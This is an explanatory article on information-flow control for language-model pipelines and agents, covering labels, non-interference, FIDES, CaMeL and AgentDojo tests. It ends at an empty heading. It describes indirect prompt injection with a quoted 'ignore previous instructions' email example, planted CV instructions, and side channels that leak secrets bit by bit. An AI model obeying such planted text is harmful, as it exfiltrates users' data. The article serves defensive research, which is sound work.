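# Santiago Zanella-Béguelin on information-flow control for machine learning pipelines and LLM agents

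## What problem does Zanella-Béguelin address, and what is information-flow control?

Information-flow control is a computer security method that attaches labels to data, carries those labels to everything a program derives from the data, and checks them before the program acts on the data or sends it anywhere. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning for the method. Since 2023, Santiago Zanella-Béguelin, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and various colleagues have applied it to machine learning. They began with language models that draw on private documents, then moved on to AI agents, programs that let a language model take actions such as searching a mailbox or sending a message.

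According to the IMDEA Software Institute's *Santiago Zanella*, Zanella-Béguelin took a computer science degree at the National University of Rosario in Argentina, began a doctorate at the École des Mines de Paris in 2006 and worked mainly on program verification, a field that relies on proofs. In his Researchr profile, *Santiago Zanella-Béguelin*, he lists cryptography and formal verification among his interests and describes a move from Inria, the French computing institute, to Microsoft Research in Cambridge. His later papers, which ML Anthology's *Zanella-Beguelin, Santiago* catalogues, mostly concern how much information a trained model leaks. They examine, for instance, how to extract a language model and how to audit the private information that leaks through synthetic text. Nearly all of this is joint work. The four main papers on information flow each have seven to nine other authors,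 and he is not the first author of any of them, so the argument below is the group's.

### Two dangers

Suppose a company lets its staff question a model that can draw on all the company's documents. An employee asks how the year is going, and the answer includes a profit figure from a document that only the directors may read. This can happen without an attack, because the figure is relevant to the question and the model has no reliable way to determine who may see it.

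The other danger is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to steer an agent by planting instructions in data it will read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The mailbox also contains an email from a stranger, telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. If the agent complies, the stranger receives mail he could not have opened himself.

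The attack works because the user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as parts of one text. At each step, the program running the agent flattens the whole conversation so far into a single string and passes it to the model. The model answers with either text or a request to call a tool, meaning a function such as "read emails" or "send message". If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The program marks which part of the conversation came from whom, but nothing forces the model to treat the email as information rather than instructions.

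The same loop makes a defence possible, because the model can only request a tool call, and ordinary code then either makes the call or blocks it.

### Why put limits outside the model?

Most existing defences against prompt injection are model-level, which means they work on the model or on the text going in and out of it. Developers train the model to prioritise the user's instructions, warn it about injections in its standing instructions, or run a classifier that looks for suspicious text. These defences make the model less likely to obey an injection but don't guarantee that it won't. A system-level defence is code around the model that allows or blocks actions by fixed rules, whatever the model outputs.

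The group made its case for the second kind most compactly in Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a June 2026 article from a project that Zanella-Béguelin led with Boris Köpf. The group starts from the premise that models behave stochastically, make mistakes and may follow malicious text. Better training and better classifiers have made bad actions less likely, but still possible. Designers should therefore assume that a model's mistake or an attacker's injection can make an agent do anything it can do for its user. On this view, if an agent can forward mail on request, a stranger can cause it to forward mail. If so, limiting the damage requires restricting the agent's actions, and the model's output must not be able to change those restrictions.

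Kolluri and colleagues support their premise about model-level defences with several studies. In one of them, Milad Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that they could bypass 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. This is good evidence about those 12, but it doesn't prove that every later defence will fail. A reader who expects models to become very hard to fool may find the group's working assumption too pessimistic, since people already accept spam filters that let some spam through.

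The comparison with spam is weaker than it looks, though. A low failure rate on a test set describes only the attacks in that set, whereas a real attacker chooses the input and can keep trying until something works. One success may be enough if the agent sends out a customer database. Costa and colleagues demand deterministic guarantees for critical applications, and name business, banking and medicine. For an agent that recommends restaurants, the worst-case assumption may well do more harm than good. The dispute depends on the stakes and on how hard attackers will try, and it is reasonable to be pessimistic about both when an agent has access to company mail.

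A developer who accepts this assumption must still choose how to limit the agent. Removing the "send" tool would make the agent safe but rather useless. The agent could instead ask its user before every important action, which is common practice, but Microsoft warns that constant requests make users less vigilant. Information-flow control decides whether to permit an action based on the data behind it. The same tool call can be allowed in one conversation and blocked in another because the agent has read different things.

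The article objects to relying "solely" on probabilistic protection, but it does not give up on the model. "The Price of Intelligence", which Zanella-Béguelin had already written with Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Yonatan Zunger, covers three weaknesses of language models: hallucination (fluent statements that are false), prompt injection, and jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that the model drops its own safety rules. *Communications of the ACM*, on its author page for Ahmed Salem, calls the three a "significant but surmountable challenge" to wide adoption. Information-flow control mainly addresses prompt injection, as its assumptions show.

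### What the guarantees take for granted

A security guarantee always holds against a particular adversary. Costa and colleagues trust the user, the model that plans the agent's actions, the developer's standing instructions and the descriptions that tell the model what each tool does. Kolluri and colleagues also trust the tools' code. Neither group trusts all of the data. The adversary can tamper with whatever tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of certain tool calls, but cannot directly see the model's inputs or outputs.

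For example, a search of a company's own database returns confidential data from a trusted source, while a search of the public web returns public data that anyone may have written. The web search can also leak information, since the visit may show up in a website's statistics. An agent that puts a secret in a web query has leaked it even if it never sends a message.

Information-flow control doesn't protect against attacks or errors that come through a party it trusts. A jailbreak comes from the user, so it carries a trusted label. If an attacker alters a tool description, the system still treats it as the developer's text, and its hidden instructions steer the agent without being labeled untrusted. A sales figure that the model hallucinates gets the correct label for its sources even though the figure is wrong.

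Costa and colleagues point out that models also misinterpret users and make needless tool calls, even when all the data is trusted. If a user asks an agent to cancel Tuesday's meeting and it cancels Thursday's, a check for untrusted data won't catch the error. Training, testing and classifiers remain the main protection against all of these failures, so the group argues that system-level guarantees should complement work on the model. However, a check on who may read a message can stop a leak caused by an honest mistake, because the check applies regardless of why the model proposed to send the message.

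### Labels, joins and checks

Microsoft illustrates that last point with an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't allowed to see the numbers yet. Without restrictions, the agent might read both emails and tell Marco the numbers.

With information-flow control, each email enters the agent with a confidentiality label, a mark saying who may read it. For Priya's email that is {Alex, Priya}, and for Marco's it is {Alex, Marco}. The agent has read both by the time it writes to Marco, so its reply may contain something from either, and the only people who may read the reply are those who could have read both emails:

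{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Before the agent sends anything, a policy engine (ordinary code that applies the rules) compares the recipients with this label. Marco is not in {Alex}, so the agent may not send him the reply automatically. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, its label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply automatically.

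The engine labels a reply without checking its content. Even a note reading "Thanks, back to you on Monday" would get the label {Alex}, so the agent could not send it to Marco, or to Priya, who has no right to read Marco's email. If the agent had answered Marco before opening Priya's email, the engine would have labelled the answer {Alex, Marco} and let it go out. Nobody can trace information precisely through a language model and show which inputs shaped which words, so Costa and colleagues count every input towards the output's label by default.

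The operation that combines two labels is called the join, written ⊔. Labels are ordered by strictness, where *x* ⊑ *y* means that *y* is at least as strict as *x*, so data may safely pass from label *x* to label *y*. The join of two labels is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. A set of labels in which every pair has a join (and a counterpart in the other direction, which the group does not need) is a lattice.

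When labels are lists of readers, a stricter label allows fewer people. Only {Alex} and the empty set are contained in both {Alex, Priya} and {Alex, Marco}, so only they are at least as strict as both. The empty set would be safe, but it would keep the reply even from Alex. The join is the larger of the two, {Alex}, and for reader lists it is always the intersection. The agent's context label covers everything it has read so far. By definition, *x* ⊑ *x* ⊔ *y* for any *y*, so this label can stay the same or become stricter as the agent reads on, but it never loosens by itself.

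Trust works by the same algebra. An integrity label is a mark saying whether a piece of data comes from a trusted source. Here "untrusted" is the stricter label, because a system has to restrict what it does with untrusted data, and joining the two gives

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

A result is doubtful if any of its sources is doubtful. Integrity labels can also list everyone who may have written the data. The join of these labels is the union of their lists, since anyone who could have altered one of the sources could have influenced the result.

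| What the label records | Which label is stricter | Join | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, in two levels | secret | secret if either source is | public ⊔ secret = secret |
| Permitted readers | the shorter list | intersection | {Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex} |
| Trust, in two levels | untrusted | untrusted if either source is | trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted |
| Possible writers | the longer list | union | {Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Priya, Marco} |

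Each piece of data carries two labels, one for confidentiality and one for integrity, and the system joins each kind separately. In the example of the agent asked to summarise project emails for a manager, the user's request is trusted and the stranger's email is untrusted. Once the agent's model has read that email, the context and every tool call the model then proposes are untrusted too. A policy that permits consequential actions (tool calls with effects that matter, such as sending an email or making a payment) only from a trusted context will therefore block the agent from sending the mailbox's top email to the stranger. The policy engine needs only the label showing that an untrusted email entered the context, so it does not have to recognise the attack or even find the sentence that contains it.

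Each rule blocks some actions that the other allows. An injection that tells the agent to delete the user's calendar reveals nothing to anyone, so the confidentiality rule would allow it and the integrity rule has to block it. An agent working entirely from trusted company files could still send one of them to the wrong person, which the confidentiality rule has to prevent. Costa and colleagues note that under the confidentiality rule alone, an attacker may still choose the agent's action through an injection, but cannot make the agent send data to people who may not read it.

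The guarantee, as Kolluri and colleagues state it, depends on someone having labelled the data appropriately and specified the policies correctly. If a system trusts every email from a colleague's address and a thief has the colleague's password, the system will treat the thief's instructions as trusted and the engine will let the agent act on them. The rules also restrict honest users. The rule that stops the stranger's theft also blocks the summary for the manager, because the agent wrote it after reading an untrusted email.

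## How can a model use private documents without leaking them to the wrong reader?

If the readers of an output are known in advance, the system can withhold from the model any documents those readers aren't allowed to see. This is better than checking the finished message against its label, which can only let the message through or block it. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues worked out the withholding approach in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023), before the group turned to agents.

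Their running example is an assistant that helps several people write a document together. It should use everything the co-authors share, such as earlier reports and meeting notes. If some of them also know about a secret project, its files should not affect what the assistant suggests to the group.

### What the whole group may read

Each document *d* has a label ℓ(*d*), the set of users who may read it. For a collection of documents *D* and a group of users *U*, the projection *D*_U contains the documents that every member of the group may read:

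*D*_U = {*d* ∈ *D* : *U* ⊆ ℓ(*d*)}

Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie may all read the minutes of a meeting, but only Alice and Bob may read a budget. When Alice and Bob write together, their projection contains both documents. If Charlie joins them, it contains only the minutes. Adding a co-author can remove documents from the projection but never add any.

The privacy goal is non-interference, the guarantee that data a user may not read has no effect at all on what that user sees. Let *f*(*x*, *D*, *U*) be the system's output when group *U* sends the query *x*. Because models are random, the definition compares probabilities. For every query, every group, every set of outputs *S* and every pair of collections *D* and *D*′,

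if *D*_U = *D*′_U, then Pr[*f*(*x*, *D*, *U*) ∈ *S*] = Pr[*f*(*x*, *D*′, *U*) ∈ *S*].

In the example, the assistant would have to offer Alice, Bob and Charlie the same suggestions with the same probabilities even if someone rewrote or deleted the budget. Even together, the three could not find out from the assistant whether a budget exists. An assistant that never quoted the budget would still fail the test if its tone became gloomier in a bad year. The definition has to hold even against an adversary who is logged in, can inspect the model's parameters and can send it any query.

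### Three ways to build the assistant

One design fine-tunes a single model on everybody's documents, meaning that it trains an existing model further on them, and relies on differential privacy to limit the damage. Differentially private training caps how much each user's data can change the model and adds noise. It guarantees that for any two collections that differ only in one user's data,

Pr[*f*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*f*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

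A smaller ε means more privacy. If δ is negligible, one person's data can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at ε = 10. Wutschitz and colleagues note that in theory only values up to 1 offer meaningful protection, although values up to 10 have made known attacks less effective in practice.

This guarantee is a poor fit for shared documents because it protects the people who contributed the data, whereas an access list restricts who may read it. A company secret usually appears in many people's files. When δ is zero, a guarantee of ε for one person's data weakens to *k*ε for the combined data of *k* people, so at ε = 1, a secret that ten people have mentioned is protected only at ε = 10. Removing duplicates helps but misses some of the overlap, and the company may not know who has been discussing the same thing.

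The noise also affects all readers equally because they use the same model, so training that hides a profit figure from the staff hides it from the directors too. Each retraining on the same data uses up more of a limited privacy budget, which makes it hard to keep up with new documents and changed access rights. Differential privacy amounts to non-interference only when ε and δ are both zero, and a model can achieve that only by learning nothing from the private documents. Wutschitz and colleagues therefore treat releasing a model trained with differential privacy as declassification, a deliberate decision to let more people read something.

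Another design is to train a separate model for each group, using only the documents in that group's projection. This satisfies non-interference because no model is trained on a document that its users may not read. But the number of models grows quickly with the number of users. Three users form seven groups (three single users, three pairs and all three together), ten form 1,023, and twenty form more than a million. A company could skip groups that share no documents, but it would still have to retrain every affected model whenever somebody changed teams or lost access to a file.

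The design that Wutschitz and colleagues favour uses one model, *g*, trained only on public data. When a query arrives, the system searches the documents that the whole group may read and adds relevant passages to the model's input:

*f*(*x*, *D*, *U*) = *g*(*x*, *D*_U)

Non-interference follows because two collections with the same projection for *U* give the same right-hand side, and therefore the same output distribution. If an ordinary employee asks how the year is going, the directors' profit figure never reaches the model, so no wording of the question can extract it. Revoking someone's access means updating a list, without retraining the model.

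The equation must hold for the search as well as the model. If a search engine ranked passages by how rare their words are across the whole company archive, forbidden documents would change the order of permitted ones, and non-interference would fail. The access lists must also be correct, and even then they don't stop an attacker from sharing a misleading document with a victim whose assistant then relies on it. Wutschitz and colleagues suggest also filtering by integrity labels, so that a user could restrict the assistant to trustworthy sources.

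### How much did retrieval help?

The group tested usefulness with GPT-3 davinci, a model from 2020, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The tests needed documents with known readers, so the group used scientific articles from Elsevier and arXiv and treated each author as a user who could read only the articles they had written or co-written. The model received the first part of an abstract and had to predict the rest. The main tests covered 1,926 abstracts from Elsevier and 50,019 from arXiv, all by authors with other articles in the collection.

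The measure was perplexity, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the words that actually follow. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to giving the right token (a word or part of a word) a one-in-ten chance each time. With the first 10% of the abstract as the prompt, the results were:

| What the model could draw on | Elsevier | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| No private articles | 10.9 | 12.6 |
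| Fine-tuning on all the articles | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Retrieval from a random other author's articles | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| Retrieval from the authors' other articles | 9.71 | 10.6 |
| Retrieval from all the authors' articles, including the current one | 8.60 | 7.82 |

The last row, which follows the more detailed figures in the paper's appendix, overstates the benefit of retrieval. An abstract summarises its article, so a system that can search the finished article will often find the same statements in nearly the same words. The perplexity of 9.71 better indicates how the assistant would help with something new, and it is still 11% lower than for the model without private articles. Retrieving a random author's articles made the predictions worse, so the gain came from relevant text, not just a longer prompt. Some of the gain may come from the authors' habitual phrasing, which also lowers perplexity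 when the model can match it.

On a separate sample of 50 abstracts, the group compared retrieval with models fine-tuned on the same authors' articles. Lower scores are better. The two approaches scored nearly the same on Elsevier, at 8.42 for retrieval and 8.50 for the fine-tuned models, but retrieval did clearly better on arXiv, at 8.45 compared with 10.6.

The comparison with differential privacy is much weaker, because the group never trained a differentially private model, which the fine-tuning service for GPT-3 didn't offer. Instead, they used a model fine-tuned on all articles without any protection as an upper bound on performance, reasoning that adding noise could only make it worse. But that fine-tuning barely helped on Elsevier and hurt performance on arXiv, so the bound may reflect this particular training run more than the effect of differential privacy. The experiment also didn't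 include any attempt to extract secrets, so the case for the privacy of retrieval rests on the equation.

### When nobody knows the reader yet

Retrieval under access rights works if the readers are known before the model runs. Often they aren't, because someone later forwards an email to a new person, or a program stores an answer and reuses it for another user. The system then has to label the answer with the join of the labels on everything the model read, which is often stricter than the answer requires. This problem is called label creep, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes its end state, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

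Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for labels that the answer doesn't need to carry. In one of their examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A web search returns a trusted page that puts the population at about 8.4 million and an untrusted page that says around 8 million. The model answers 8.4 million. By default the answer is labeled untrusted, although the trusted page alone would have been enough to produce it.

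Their method, which they call a label propagator, has four steps:

1. The system runs the model on the question *x* with all the documents *C* and gets an answer *y*.
2. It looks for a less restrictive label *L*′ such that the documents permitted at *L*′, written *C*|L′, still make the same answer nearly as likely.
3. It runs the model again on *C*|L′ alone and gets a new answer *y*′.
4. It returns *y*′ with the label *L*′ and discards *y*.

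"Nearly as likely" means that the perplexity of the original answer rises by no more than a chosen tolerance λ:

perplexity(*y* | *x*, *C*|L′) − perplexity(*y* | *x*, *C*) ≤ λ

Testing every subset of a large document collection would take far too many model calls, so the search covers only subsets that correspond to a label. If the labels are just "trusted" and "untrusted", the only alternative to test is leaving out all the untrusted documents. If every document has its own label, the number of model calls can still grow exponentially.

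Even when the test shows that the smaller set supports *y*, the model generates the answer again from that set alone, because it wrote *y* after reading the excluded documents and *y* may contain traces of them that the perplexity test doesn't detect. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports that many frontier models with a secret word in their context gave it away directly in more than 20% of cases when writing about other things, and that a report on an unrelated subject picked up phrases such as "running out of money". The leaks came from open-ended writing, while short jokes revealed almost nothing. The excluded documents are not in the model's input during the second run, so a mistake in the search can make the answer worse but cannot put their text into it.

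### How often does it find the right documents?

Siddiqui and colleagues built a synthetic test from 128 documents containing invented social security numbers and dates of birth. Each of the 64 questions came with 14 documents, and the method had to search about 16,000 possible subsets for every smallest set that contained the answer. It found exactly the right sets for 86% of the questions. When they instead asked the model which documents it had used, the result was exactly right for 2% of questions with the smaller model and 13% with the larger one.

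Their agent test was closer to real use but tiny. The researchers wrote 40 conversations by hand, each with a search of the web, email or a calendar. In 20 of them, the agent could answer without the untrusted results. The method found a better label in 17 of those 20 cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. Asking the model found one in 9 and 16 cases, respectively, which was much better than it did on the synthetic data. The regenerated answers matched the reference answers about as well as the originals did. On a larger set of questions about paired news articles, the method improved only 57% of the labels that could be improved when using the smaller model, and 39% when using the larger.

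All these results come from Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, released in 2023. Simply asking the model worked better with the larger version in both the synthetic and the agent tests, so current models might close much of the gap. The results also depended heavily on λ, and its best value differed between datasets. The second run is the more durable part of the method because it protects the text of the answer whichever model is used.

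### Can the choice of documents leak a secret?

Siddiqui and colleagues claim that the returned answer depends only on documents at or below its label, even if an attacker has planted text in other documents. This is true once the label is fixed, but the system chooses the label in the first two steps, when it still has access to the documents it later excludes.

Suppose a public notice announces a product launch in May, and a secret memo either confirms May or moves the launch to September. Marco, who may read only the notice, asks Alex's agent for the date, and the agent has both documents. If the memo confirms May, the agent first answers "May". The notice alone supports that answer, so the agent may send Marco the version regenerated from the notice. If the memo says September, the notice doesn't support the first answer, so the answer's label stays secret and the policy engine blocks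 the reply. Marco can then infer from the silence that the memo contradicts the notice.

Marco can receive only words from documents he may read, but the memo has still affected what he sees. The method therefore doesn't satisfy non-interference, unlike retrieval in the 2023 design, where the system determines the permitted set without consulting the forbidden documents.

Security researchers have long known about this kind of leak. In *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2015) show how a short program can copy a secret into a public variable when the secret determines whether another variable's label changes. They fix this by giving the label a label of its own. In the launch date example, the decision that an answer is public would be as secret as the memo that influenced it, so the agent could not reveal that decision to Marco, either by replying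 or by staying silent.

With two labels, the leak is at most one bit per question, which would be acceptable in many systems, but it becomes serious if someone can keep asking. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a comparable weakness in CaMeL, another system that tracks labels in AI agents. Each attempt reveals whether the security policy blocked it, so a loop that retries freely can extract an entire secret bit by bit.

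One way to close the channel is to answer each reader using only the documents that reader is allowed to see, without first checking whether the secret documents agree. The system is then back to retrieval under access rights, and Marco will sometimes be told "May" when the company already knows it will be September.

For integrity labels, the same weakness does less damage. An attacker can add distracting text that makes the system keep the "untrusted" label, which can block an action the user wanted, but none of that text can enter an answer regenerated from trusted documents. Costa and colleagues write that their later framework for agents could support this kind of propagator, but they left it out for simplicity.

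### Tracing influence inside the model

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure directly which inputs affected an output. It slightly perturbs the numerical representation of a passage and estimates how much information about the change shows up in the model's next token. In its example of an agent that screens job applicants, an instruction hidden in a CV contributes an estimated 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's own criteria. A computer-checked proof shows that the measure does not understate the information flow for sufficiently small perturbations around a given prompt. The proof doesn't cover larger changes, such as replacing the passage with a different one.

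That gap matters most when the model is confident. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the signal GIF uses can almost vanish even when a passage decides the answer, because a tiny change barely moves a nearly certain output. Sightline uses attention, the mechanism that carries information from one part of a text to another in a model, and learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate that the output used an input. With its threshold set to miss about 1% of real influences, it correctly removed 44% to 66% of the inputs that had no influence, depending on the model. In a test with an agent under attack, at a looser setting, it removed half of the label creep, and a policy based on the remaining labels blocked all 34 malicious tool calls.

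Sightline needs one extra pass through the model and keeps the original answer. If it misses an influence, that answer goes out with a label that is too permissive. The second run in Siddiqui and colleagues' method would have kept the excluded text out. Sightline's 1% figure is also an average over calls similar to those used to set the threshold, and an attacker can look for calls that are different. A developer could use Sightline to choose the documents and then generate a new answer from only those, but the choice itself could leak in the same way as Marco's launch date.

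## How does FIDES stop a planted instruction from steering an agent?

If an agent isn't allowed to act after reading an untrusted email, a stranger can't use that email to steal the user's mail, but the agent also can't send a summary to a manager. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) to allow more ordinary tasks like this. FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, so the context stays trusted and the agent can keep acting.

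### Labels in the agent loop

Costa and colleagues divide the agent's code into a planner and a planning loop. The planner stores the conversation history and selects whether to query the model, call a tool or finish with an answer. It mostly does what the model requests. The planning loop carries out each step and returns the result to the planner.

A tool call carries the context label from the moment the model requested it. The loop checks the call against the policy and, if it allows the call, labels the result:

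label of result = label of the call ⊔ labels of the arguments ⊔ labels of the stored data the tool reads

Anything the tool writes gets the same label, so an agent can't make untrusted text trusted by saving it to a file and reopening it.

The check can enforce both basic policies from the earlier email examples. The policy for consequential actions covers the arguments as well as the choice of tool. The confidentiality policy requires that everyone who can read a channel, such as the members of a group chat, be allowed to read the data sent to it.

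### Why a basic planner gets stuck

A basic planner adds every tool result to the conversation, so one untrusted email blocks all later consequential actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to read the top three emails and send them to a colleague on Slack. The agent needs two calls, `read_emails` and `send_message`, but the loop blocks the second call because the model has already read the emails.

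The user had asked for exactly that message. The model could choose the tool and the result's recipient without reading the emails, and FIDES makes use of this.

### Hiding data and revealing a little of it

When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the label of each field with the context label. If a field would make the context label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the model might see an email's date but `#read_emails_0.subject` in place of its subject. Trusted fields stay visible in a trusted context. Once the context is untrusted, FIDES also shows untrusted fields, because hiding them would gain nothing.

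The model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. In the Slack example, it requests `send_message` with the colleague as the recipient and `#read_emails_0` as the message. Ordinary code then replaces the variable name with the emails. The choice of tool and recipient is trusted, but the message is not. The strict policy for consequential actions would block this call because it covers every argument. But FIDES labels each argument separately, so a developer can require a trusted recipient and allow an untrusted message.

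Summarising the emails requires a model to read them. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed having a privileged model plan and call tools while a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. FIDES gives its planner a tool called `query_llm`, which sends a question and some variables to a quarantined model and puts the answer in a new variable. The planner can then have the emails summarised and send the summary to the manager without seeing the emails or the summary. An instruction in one of the emails may still distort the summary, or leave it empty, but it can't make the planner call another tool.

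Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text. An `inspect` tool adds a variable's contents to the planner's context, and the context label becomes stricter to match. To limit what gets through, the planner can query the quarantined model for an answer of a narrow type, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. Constrained decoding enforces the type by restricting the model to tokens that keep its answer in the required form.

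FIDES makes the type part of the label. It orders types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A yes-or-no answer extracted from an untrusted public email gets the label ((untrusted, public), bool). A policy can accept this label for a consequential action and reject ((untrusted, public), string), because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while free text could contain new instructions.

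However, the join of bool and bool is bool, so a context with ten yes-or-no answers has the same label as a context with one, although it may hold ten bits of untrusted information. A developer who relies on the one-bit limit would also have to limit the number of questions.

### A meeting request, call by call

Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to read the top three emails, check whether any requests a meeting and, if so, create the calendar event. Suppose one email proposes a meeting.

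| Call | What the planner's model sees | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `read_emails`, for three emails | `#read_emails_0` | trusted |
| `query_llm`, asking whether the emails request a meeting, with a yes-or-no answer | `#query_llm_0` | trusted |
| `inspect`, on `#query_llm_0` | true | untrusted, type bool |
| `query_llm`, asking for the event details in a fixed structure | `#query_llm_1` | untrusted, type bool |
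| `set_event`, with `#query_llm_1` | the result of the call | depends on the label of that result |

If the answer had been false, the planner would have stopped after `inspect`. The planner could not do this task with hidden variables alone, because it has to read the answer before deciding whether to create an event.

The loop permits `set_event` only if the developer has relaxed the policy to accept an untrusted Boolean in the context and untrusted event details as an argument. Costa and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a Boolean alone is unlikely to lead to an injection. That seems right, since a true-or-false value can't contain an instruction such as "forward the mailbox". The sender of an email can still cause a wrong answer or supply misleading details, so the user may end up with a bogus meeting in the calendar.

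### How CaMeL differs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses a quarantined model, but it fixes the plan earlier. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a planning model reads only the user's trusted request and writes a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records at every tool call. Willison credits CaMeL with addressing a flaw in his own pattern, in which planted text can still corrupt the data that goes into a correctly chosen call even though the planner is isolated.

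A CaMeL program can include a condition, so it could handle the meeting request with "if there is a request, create the event". Tool results can select one of the program's existing branches but can't add a new one. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) traced most of the failed tasks in their CaMeL systems to fixing the branches in advance, because some necessary steps became apparent only after a tool returned its data.

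FIDES chooses one call at a time and can base each choice on whatever it has seen so far. If a user asks it to do everything due today on a trusted to-do list, the planner can read the list and pick the right tools. If the list is untrusted, the planner would have to either rely on narrow answers or read the list and lose the ability to take consequential actions.

### What did the AgentDojo test find?

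Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, each with a goal for the attacker. The group paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment, used GPT-4o as the model and averaged the results over five runs. The completion rates below are for runs without attacks and weight each environment equally.

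| Planner | Successful injections | Mean task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Tool filter, a probabilistic defence | 20 | not reported |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 42% |
| Variables only, with checks | 0 | 46% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 50% |

The tool filter uses a model at the start to pick the tools the task needs and removes the others. It was the best probabilistic defence in earlier AgentDojo results, and FIDES without checks did about as well. Hiding data makes attacks less likely to succeed, but only the checks stop the planner from acting on an untrusted variable after reading it.

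The zeros depend on a manual review, because AgentDojo's own scorer counted three successful injections against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues found that the scorer sometimes counted calls that the policy had blocked, a problem that *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports too. They also excluded attacks that only altered text, and harmless actions that their policies allowed, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. So the zeros mean that no attack led to an action that the policies prohibited, although planted text could still affect what the user read.

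The policies in the test were also looser than the two basic ones. For payments, the policy checked the choice of tool but not the arguments, so a payment the user had requested could go to an account number from an untrusted document. A message could go out if it satisfied the confidentiality policy or if the model had requested it in a trusted context. The second condition is based on the assumption that an agent sending confidential data without untrusted influence is doing what its user wants.

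### The cost depends on the model

The paper's introduction reports, without naming a model, that hiding and revealing data reduces task completion by only 6.3%. The detailed results show that this figure is for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, with policy checks switched off. Under those conditions, the basic planner completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 78%. With GPT-4o, the gap was 23.7 percentage points, mainly because GPT-4o used variables and the quarantined model inconsistently.

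A company that switched from an unprotected agent to FIDES with checks would lose about 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1, a loss that neither figure measures. But a company that has already decided to enforce the policies would gain from FIDES, which beat the basic planner with checks by 8 points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. In later tests with o3-mini and o4-mini, Kolluri and colleagues reported that FIDES completed 10.7% more tasks without human approval than a basic agent with checks.

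Travel tasks with GPT-4o were an exception to the average. The basic planner with checks completed 73% of them, while FIDES completed 41%. Many of these tasks use tools that the policies allow even in an untrusted context, so hiding data brought little benefit and gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

Some tasks were also completed largely by luck. The planner with only variables could not read untrusted data, yet with GPT-4o it sometimes picked the right hotel without seeing the ratings. Its average completion rate with checks fell from 46% with GPT-4o to 20% with o1. In a banking task, FIDES had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. AgentDojo counted the task as a success even though FIDES changed the password because one amount was large, without opening the transaction's subject line.

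### How far do these results carry?

AgentDojo's data has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. If an attack used the body of any email, they treated the body of every email as untrusted. This tests whether the checks work when the labels are right, but a company has to label its data without knowing which attacks will come. The method may also understate how useful FIDES could be, because a real system could trust some authenticated senders.

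The tested planner could query a quarantined model and inspect variables, but Costa and colleagues left out constrained decoding because they considered it unnecessary for most of the tasks. The test therefore provides no evidence of how well policies based on narrow types work, including the one the meeting example relies on.

AgentDojo is also a less informative test of the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version in which several agents share the work, and GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any system-level defence. They warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might still succeed, and cite a large public competition in which attackers beat every frontier model.

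FIDES did badly on a different test in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which was to detect whether data from a given source had actually influenced a given action. It found 54% of the real flows, and only about half of its alarms were correct. The paper's own tool, NeuroTaint, scored above 90% on both measures, on a benchmark built by the same researchers. False alarms are expected because FIDES counts everything a model has read as an influence. The missed flows are more worrying, because the benchmark includes data that passes from one session to another, and a guarantee based on labels fails if the labels don't travel with the data.

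### What can an agent's choices reveal?

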